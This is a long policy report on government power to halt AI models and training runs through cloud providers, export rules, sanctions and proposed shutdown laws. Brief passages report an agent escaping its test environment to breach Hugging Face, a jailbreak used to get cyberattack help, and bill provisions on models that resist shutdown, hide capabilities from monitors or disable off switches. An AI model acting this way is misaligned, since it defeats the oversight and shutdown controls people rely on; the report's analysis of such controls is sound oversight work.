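The withdrawal affected American customers as much as foreign ones. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone who could have used it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could go back to an older one. Customers had also had only three days to build anything that depended on Fable 5, and the same order a year after release would have been far more disruptive.

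The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, which could have slowed the company's research. No public report shows that the order interrupted a training run.

### The dispute over the order

Commerce gave no details of its national security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised the same concern with officials that week.

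Anthropic argued that the danger was small. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

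Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's claims. Anthropic's wider argument is more persuasive, namely that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, since it doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

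The order was also a poor match for the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American hacker as for a foreign one. Commerce probably based the order on nationality because export controls apply to foreigners, and it had no clear power to withdraw a model from Americans. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, which addressed the government's concern more fully than the order required.

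Lawyers also questioned whether Commerce had the authority it claimed, mainly because using a model remotely may not count as an export. The government lifted the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had decided the question.

Anthropic would have found this order harder to fight than the February one. Several of its successful claims in California relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which does not apply to export control decisions. Even if it had won as quickly as it did in March, 17 days after suing, the order would have been almost over by then.

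### What remains untested

Because Anthropic complied promptly in June, the government did not need to go to its cloud providers. If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could have tried sending a similar letter to AWS, which could have removed the models from Bedrock itself. Stopping Anthropic's own services would have been harder, because they run on several companies' machines and each company would have had to identify the machines involved.

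The government would depend even more on whoever runs the machines if it wanted to withdraw a model from systems the developer cannot reach. For example, Anthropic cannot shut down Claude on the military's own systems, so only the military or the contractor hosting the model could shut it down.

In February, the government threatened Anthropic's providers as a group but never made them choose. In June, it withdrew finished models with Anthropic's cooperation. No public report of either episode shows the government ordering a named cloud provider to suspend Anthropic's computing, so neither episode tested whether a provider would stop a training run against Anthropic's wishes.

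## Sanctions and export rules that made providers cut off foreign customers

Governments have found it easier to make cloud providers drop foreign customers than domestic ones, because sanctions and export controls are meant to restrict dealings with foreigners. Since 2022, the large American providers have withdrawn many services from Russian businesses, and Microsoft briefly cut off an Indian oil refiner. In November 2026, the United States began restricting how much computing data centers abroad may supply to Chinese companies.

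### Russia, 2022–2024

The first cut-offs came after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. They were voluntary, since no sanctions yet prohibited selling cloud services to ordinary Russian companies. Oracle announced on March 2 that it had suspended all its operations in Russia. Microsoft halted new sales there on March 4, AWS stopped accepting new customers based in Russia or Belarus on March 8, and Google Cloud stopped accepting new Russian customers on March 10. AWS probably lost little by acting early, since it had no data centers or offices in Russia and said its biggest customers there were foreign companies with Russian development teams.

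A halt to new sales does not affect machines that a customer already rents. A Russian company that was using AWS in March 2022 could keep using it as long as it could pay, but paying became harder when Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Russia that month.

The European Union imposed its bans by amending Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia. In October 2022, it banned IT consultancy for the Russian government and for companies established in Russia. In December 2023, it banned supplying them with software for managing a business or for industrial design and manufacturing. Companies had until March 20, 2024 to wind down contracts signed before December 19, 2023. Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and certain partner countries were exempt until June 20, 2024. The EU later extended that exemption to the end of September, after which suppliers needed an authorization.

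As the March deadline approached, Softline, a large Russian software reseller, published a notice that Microsoft would suspend business customers' access to its cloud products on March 20. Softline listed more than 50 products, including Azure, and said Amazon planned similar restrictions. Microsoft then postponed its suspension to the end of the month, which gave customers more time to find replacements.

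On June 12, 2024, the US Treasury prohibited Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with technical support and cloud services for business-management and design software. The ban took effect on September 12. It exempted services to companies in Russia that Americans owned or controlled, and services for closing or selling businesses that were not Russian-owned.

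Neither ban covered renting computing power by itself. A Russian developer that rented bare machines and trained a model with its own software might have fallen outside both, although other sanctions could still have applied. The EU narrowed this gap in October 2025 by extending its service bans to AI and high-performance computing.

There is little evidence of how well the providers complied, because they do not publish how many Russian accounts they closed or missed. An older case shows how they can miss customers. In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay more than $3.3 million to settle US claims about sales it had made between 2012 and 2019, mostly to sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft had reported the sales itself. It often sold through resellers and lacked complete information about the final customers. A Russian company could try to evade the later bans by renting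 machines through an intermediary in another country.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns 49% of the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, freezing its assets in the EU and barring European companies from providing it with money or other economic resources. On July 22, Microsoft cut Nayara's employees off from their Outlook email and Teams, its program for messaging and meetings.

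Nayara announced on July 28 that it had sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither US nor Indian law required an American company to stop serving an Indian one, and that Microsoft was withholding data and tools that Nayara had paid for in full. It asked the court for an interim order restoring its access. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court had ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about continued service.

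Microsoft therefore went beyond what local law required, but it may still have had a legal reason to act. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and cover business done there, and Microsoft has subsidiaries and data centers in several EU countries. If any of them helped to serve Nayara, Microsoft risked breaking EU law by continuing, but it is unclear whether any did. Microsoft quickly restored service, which suggests that it had more choice than it first thought or that it found an arrangement the EU would tolerate.

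A multinational provider may follow the strictest law that affects any part of its business. An American provider could therefore respond to European sanctions on a developer by cutting off the developer's access to machines in a third country, at least until the developer got to court.

A company can work around eight days without email, and Nayara switched to an Indian email provider in the meantime. A training cluster would also need time to recover after a suspension ended, as Railway's machines did.

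### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued an interim final rule to stop this. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. An interim final rule is binding immediately, but the public can still comment on it.

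The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that it does or will. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

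BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

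A customer with access to 758 H100s is therefore just over the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gets the same figure and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also exceed it.

This is very little computing by the standards of frontier AI. At the 34% of peak speed that Heim and colleagues assumed, 758 H100s would take about 12 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let suppliers ship more than twice the threshold to a customer each year without a license. Any foreign cluster large enough to train a leading model would far exceed the threshold.

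Customers cannot easily avoid the limit by dividing their work, because BIS counts data centers together if they share computing resources and workloads, even if they are linked only digitally. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

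#### Checking customers

BIS expects chip suppliers to find out who the customers of the data centers they supply are. A supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of its tenants. If the data center refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

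This makes foreign data centers do part of what Heim and colleagues called the "verifier" role. A data center that does not check its tenants may lose its supply of chips, a serious threat to a growing business. But the checks cover ownership and the amount of computing, and only to a limited extent what the tenant does with it, so they would not reveal whether a training run was dangerous.

#### Chips already abroad

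The rule also affects chips that data centers installed before November 2026. If an operator starts using them to give restricted companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires BIS authorization. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centers run by US companies are not exempt, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Google would therefore need a license to start renting 758 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese developer.

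Operators already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This puts their future supply of chips at risk but does not directly order them to turn anything off. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift.

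Operators must also have the license by the deadline, not just apply for it. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware. If BIS is slow to answer, an operator may have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its supply of new chips.

Katten advises data centers to write into their contracts a right to suspend or terminate service for restricted use and resale. This right would make it easier for an operator to cut off a tenant without breaking the contract. The firm also found an inconsistency in how the rule treats "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for these systems, but its introduction appears to require a license for them after 90 days.

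The rule lets BIS act against particular companies before the 90 days are over. It can send them "is informed" letters like the one Anthropic received in June, although these letters would concern the supply of chips.

### Whether BIS has this power

The rule departs from BIS's earlier position that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the new rule.

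BIS's best defense is that the rule mostly regulates chips, which BIS clearly has the authority to control. Export licenses often depend on what the buyer will do with an item, so BIS has a good argument for refusing a new shipment to a data center that will serve restricted companies. Its argument is weaker for chips already in place, because when an operator in Malaysia takes on a new tenant, BIS has to call the change of tenant a transfer even though no chips move.

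BIS also claims that part of this prohibition has existed since 2023. It says an older rule already required a license for exports to data centers where a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of the computing remotely. BIS says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable.

BIS's statements from the time make its claim hard to accept. In October 2023, it wrote that it was concerned about China renting computing from abroad and still considering how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). In May 2025, BIS described supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That wording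 would have been oddly mild if BIS had thought many of these arrangements were already illegal.

Most providers may not want to challenge the rule in court, because a data center operator that sued BIS would still need licenses from it, and uncertainty alone could cost the operator money. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia after BIS issued the rule. Banks also stopped lending to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company with a deal to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

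Earlier in November, Nvidia had set its own limit by telling data center operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Megaspeed and its customers

Megaspeed is a Singaporean neocloud that once belonged to a Chinese gaming company. In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

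On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, which names parties that need a license to receive controlled goods and technology. The related companies include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

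The listing makes it very hard for Megaspeed to obtain more American chips, because BIS will refuse license applications by default. The listing does not require Megaspeed to switch off chips it already has, or forbid customers to rent them. Megaspeed may still have trouble keeping its machines running if it cannot get replacement parts or software updates that fall under the export controls.

Megaspeed's landlords are a more immediate threat to its customers. The day after the listing, DayOne, the company behind the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, began telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to power at most about 25,000 H100s. Malaysia's investment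 agency also planned to advise every data center in the country not to host or serve the listed companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, moved to replace Megaspeed before the company was on the Entity List. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that it was giving all 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. Bridge gave the lenders no reason, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had cut ties after the United States began investigating Megaspeed's ownership. At that point, no court had found that Megaspeed had broken the law.

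Hindustan Times reported that Megaspeed gave Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, but Megaspeed has denied renting computing to Chinese companies. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. YTL called reports that its sites had helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connections.

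By early December 2026, no public report showed that any of these customers had lost access because of the listing. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* (2026) discusses only hypothetical interruptions. If Chinese developers were training models at DayOne's site, they would have up to 90 days to copy their checkpoints and look for another provider.

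### Comparing the delays

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt to new Russian sales | Invasion of Ukraine | Halts by Microsoft, AWS and Google | 8 to 14 days |
| EU software ban | Ban takes effect | Deadline for old contracts | 92 days |
| US ban on IT and cloud services for Russia | Announcement | Ban takes effect | 92 days |
| Nayara Energy | EU listing | Microsoft's suspension | 4 days |
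| US remote-access rule | Rule takes effect | License deadline for existing services | 90 days |
| Megaspeed | US listing | End of DayOne's contracts | About 90 days |

The longer delays were mostly policy choices. Governments and landlords allowed about three months so that customers could move and suppliers could get legal advice. Microsoft could have cut off its Russian customers much sooner, as it showed with Nayara. A 92-day wind-down would be too slow to stop a dangerous 90-day training run, because the run could start on the first day and still finish before the deadline.

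The Nayara case is the closest of these to an emergency order because the EU named a single company and the sanctions applied immediately. But Microsoft only had to block Nayara's office software accounts, not find a training run on a bare-metal cluster or confirm that the run had stopped.

Rules for a class of foreign customers are also easier for a provider to apply than an order to stop one American developer's training run. The provider can look for a Russian billing address or a Chinese parent company without knowing what the customer's machines are doing. An official who wanted to stop a single run would already know which developer it belonged to, but the provider would still have to identify the machines involved or suspend all of the developer's machines.

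DayOne also had less financial reason to keep its tenant than Amazon has to keep Anthropic. Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts were small for DayOne, whose Nusajaya site alone has 473. DayOne also wanted to sell shares to the public, and its links to Megaspeed would have made investors wary, so keeping the tenant was a greater risk to its business than losing it. If Amazon suspended Anthropic, it would risk a large part of its own investment in the company.

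The November 2026 rule would not help suspend a domestic developer's computing. Section 744.24 controls exports and transfers in foreign countries. According to National Law Review, it does not cover computing rented from a data center inside the United States, even if the customer is Chinese.

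## Proposed shutdown laws and powers outside the United States

Several proposed laws would give US officials a new power over domestic training runs or make companies prepare for a shutdown. Most place the duty on the developer. California came closest to placing a duty on cloud providers, in a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would make certain companies keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The duty would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

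- It operates a large AI system, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers that AI system to third parties, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system is large enough if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a duty on "covered developers", but none of the conditions requires a company to have built the model. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock and sells it to its own customers, so the bill would probably cover Amazon for that service. It probably would not cover Amazon as Anthropic's host in Indiana, because a provider that only rents out bare-metal servers neither operates the tenant's model nor offers it to anyone. The department could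 change this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

The bill is less likely to cover a model still in training, because such a model has no customers and earns nothing. The bill never mentions training. Officials might argue that an order to stop a model from answering also halts reinforcement learning, which depends on those answers. That argument would work only if the company were retraining a model it already sold.

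The department could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

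Officials could not use this power to stop a training run that they feared would produce a dangerous model. Incidents during structured testing would not trigger it either. Lieu's office cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for the bill. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the test ended when the agent escaped its controlled environment, but the unreleased model still would not be a commercial product.

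A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, and the request would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days.

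Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over a 30-day suspension. That is well below the $2.7 billion needed to make the provider comply in the earlier worked example. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Lieu will be the fourth-ranking leader of the new Democratic majority.

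### The FRONTIER Act

Another House bill comes closer to granting the power that Heim and colleagues found missing. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 on the same day as Lieu's bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage.

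"Development" would ordinarily include training. But the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a frontier model. Commerce could answer that the bill also covers developers who have merely "initiated the training" of such a model. The dispute would matter most early in a training run, when a suspension would be most useful.

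Commerce would address its order to the developer, but the order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended work. That would probably include a cloud provider that received a copy and kept the training run going. However, the phrase comes from the federal rule on injunctions, so the courts' disagreement over how it applies to internet companies would extend to these orders. Congress could settle the question by naming computing providers in the bill. A provider bound by the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

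Commerce could act without warning if the danger left no time to give one, and its provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. That order could last 45 days, and a final order could last another 90 and be renewed, so Commerce could halt a run for 135 days before it had to make a new finding. The developer could ask Commerce for a hearing, but until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law or the Secretary's authority. A developer that accused officials of retaliation, as Anthropic did in March, might therefore have to wait weeks for a court to hear the claim.

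In exchange, the bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model's development because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use the Defense Production Act or an export control letter for that purpose.

The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, not the emergency orders.

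### California's duty on cluster operators

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required shutdown capabilities from both AI developers and the operators of large computing clusters. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, including during training. A cluster operator would have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, so it would not have had to pick out a single run.

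Cluster operators would also have had to identify customers who rented enough computing to train such a model, assess whether they intended to do so, and keep records for seven years. These duties resemble the record-keeper and verifier roles that Heim and colleagues proposed.

The bill defined a large cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. As calculated earlier, about 38,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days, so a provider could have hosted a run large enough to trigger the developer's duty without having any duty itself. The largest sites today are well above the cluster threshold.

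California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's computing, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost and could have missed smaller dangerous ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, does not require cluster operators to be able to shut down customers.

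California's SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to prepare for a shutdown that nobody had the authority to order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a shutdown, but it would not require providers to prepare. A law would need both the authority and the duty to prepare to get a quick response, because legal review and identification take most of the time in the slow case.

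### Two narrower federal proposals

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a license for foreigners to use controlled chips over a network. The duty would fall largely on cloud providers, since they supply the access. The act could stop a Chinese company from training a model on chips in Ohio, which the November 2026 rule on foreign data centers does not cover. It would do little to restrict an American developer, although Commerce might use it to block the developer's staff abroad from using the chips.

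The Senate has not passed the act, but Congress could also restrict remote access through the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add parts of several chip bills to it. One of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced American chips or using them remotely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to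 shut the AI down.

The ban and the pause apply to developers, but they could also affect cloud providers, even if the law never mentioned cloud companies. If training were illegal, a court would have a reason to order a halt, and the provider would have firmer contractual grounds for suspension.

### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

A proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill would create a shutdown power that applies directly to data centers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security rules to data centers, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the amendment, which would add "last-resort powers" over AI. Eleven members from several parties supported it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment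 NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The clause would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system it runs, in an emergency. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed an operator was breaking them, officials could close the building or turn off its systems themselves. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

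The duty to prepare covers data centers used for training, but a model in training could not trigger a shutdown, because the emergency must involve an AI system that is already available to many people in Britain or to companies providing essential services. If a released model caused an emergency, the minister could close the whole data center, which would also stop any training there.

The House of Commons debated the clause along with many others on June 16, 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). There is no sign that it was adopted. The Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords the next day (MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) describes it), and a Lords committee later considered amendments. Part 4 of the bill would separately let ministers give directions to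 protect national security. Ministers might try to use that power against a dangerous training run in Britain, but the bill is meant to protect networks, not to control AI development.

Britain has no direct way to stop a run in the United States. It could threaten the American hosting company's business in Britain, much as European sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara. But Britain depends on American cloud companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told the June debate that AWS and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. She cited the US restrictions on Fable 5 as a reason to worry about that dependence.

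### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it places its duties on the developer of a model, which it calls the "provider". Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and require them to reduce serious risks. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

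The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell models in Europe, wherever they train them. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which gives the European Commission some influence over a training run in Indiana. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could keep the model out of Europe, but the developer could still finish training it and sell it elsewhere.

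The European Commission might learn about a large training run early, because the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If the Commission thought the run was dangerous, it could warn the US government or the cloud provider, but the act gives it no power to make the provider suspend the developer.

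| Law or proposal | Who must act | Could it bind a host that did not build the model? | Could it stop a model in training? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that operate and sell large models | Only if the host also sells the model | Probably not | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Probably, once the host knows of the order | Yes | Trahan is rewriting it |
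| SB 1047 | Developer and cluster operator | Yes | Only by the host's choice or a court order | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mainly cloud providers | Yes | Only if foreigners use the machines | Passed the House only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Apparently developers | Unclear | Yes, by pausing development | Introduced in September |
| UK last-resort powers | Data center operator | Yes, in Britain | Only after an emergency involving a released system | Apparently not adopted |
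| EU AI Act | Developer | No | Probably not | In force |

### Whether providers should have a legal duty

A provider could have a narrow duty to suspend a named customer when it receives a lawful order, or a broad duty to monitor customers and decide which training runs are dangerous. The case for the narrow duty is much stronger, because most objections are about monitoring.

Supporters of a duty on providers point to the small number of companies involved. At four of the five largest sites in Epoch's list, at least one developer uses chips that another company owns. A regulator could agree on procedures with a handful of chip owners and test those procedures every year. Opponents can answer that there are just as few developers, so the regulator could deal with them directly. That is true while developers cooperate, but a duty on providers matters when a developer refuses to stop or falsely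 claims that it has.

The provider's ability to suspend computing also matters if the developer wants to stop a run and cannot. Lieu's bill anticipates a model that interferes with its own shutdown. A model that had taken over the developer's scheduling software might also disable the developer's off switch, but the provider could still cut the network or the power from outside. This is the best argument for giving the provider a second switch. It assumes that the model has not also broken into the provider's systems, and the provider would need controls that work without the developer's software or credentials.

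A provider that owns part of the developer or competes with it is not fully independent. Supporters can reply that under the narrow duty the provider would not make the decision, and that penalties could outweigh its financial interest. The proposed financial penalties are too small to do that on their own. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would total only $300 million over 30 days, so the threat of prison might do more to persuade executives to comply.

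The narrow duty would reveal little, though developers can object that any duty would expose their secrets. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators to assess what their customers intended to train. Opponents can fairly reply that lawmakers might expand a narrow duty. If one provider failed to stop a dangerous run, lawmakers would be tempted to make all providers monitor for such runs.

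The danger of government misuse is harder to answer, because a rehearsed shutdown procedure would have made Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic easier to carry out. Supporters can point out that he announced the ban without any shutdown law, and that a statute could require written findings, time limits and a report to Congress, as the FRONTIER Act does. But the same bill would keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days, half of a 90-day run. Judicial review within a few days would be a better safeguard and need not delay the initial suspension. Other governments might also copy the duty with fewer protections.

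Critics also doubt that providers know enough about the runs they host. Under the narrow duty, the official issuing the order would have to supply that information. The FRONTIER Act would create one source for it by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The official could use such a report to tell the provider which cluster to stop.

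A duty that applied only to rented machines would give developers another reason to build their own sites. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by applying the duty to whoever operates a large cluster, as the British clause does for data centers. But if a developer ran its own site, the government would still have no separate cloud company to order to suspend its computing.

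## Provider liability for complying, refusing or acting on informal requests

A developer may still sue a provider that suspends it for the government. The provider's chances of losing depend largely on whether it obeyed a valid order, obeyed an order that a court later struck down, or acted only on an official's informal request.

### Valid orders

The Defense Production Act gives providers the clearest protection. Under section 707 (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody is liable "for damages or penalties" for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order issued under the act. If the Commerce Department allocated a developer's cluster to defense work, the developer could not recover damages from the provider for breaking their contract.

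Section 707 gives a company a defense in court, but it does not make the government reimburse a company that loses or settles. During the Vietnam War, the government used the act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a defoliant. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to reimburse their shares and legal costs, about $31 million in total. Thompson argued that section 707 implied a promise of reimbursement. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), six Supreme Court justices rejected this because the section provides "immunity, not indemnity".

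The justices did not decide whose claims section 707 bars. The Justice Department had argued that it bars only claims by customers whose orders the government has displaced or delayed, and the appeals court had agreed. A suspended developer is such a customer, so section 707 would protect the provider from the developer's claims whether it is read narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow reading, the provider could still be liable to others, such as a technician injured during a hurried shutdown.

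IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, protects anyone who acts "in good faith" in reliance on the act or on an instruction issued under it, according to the U.S. Code. Following an instruction also discharges a person's obligation, to the extent that they comply. If the Treasury sanctioned a foreign developer, the provider could therefore stop the developer's training run without owing it damages. This protection would rarely matter for a domestic run, because IEEPA probably does not cover one.

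The Export Control Reform Act does not appear to contain a similar immunity. This gap matters because an "is informed" letter is one of the fastest orders the government can issue. A provider that suspended a developer because of such a letter would have to rely on its contract or on the general rule that excuses a company from performing when a government order prevents it.

The Stored Communications Act governs when providers may disclose customers' messages and records. Section 2703(e) protects a provider that gives "information, facilities, or assistance" in accordance with a court order or other authorization under the act. Section 2707(e) gives a provider a complete defense to claims under the act "or any other law" if it relied in good faith on a court order, a subpoena or a statute, according to the U.S. Code (2012). Read literally, section 2707(e) might cover a provider that obeyed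 a court order to halt a training job, but a judge might well limit the defense to disclosures because the act is about communications and records.

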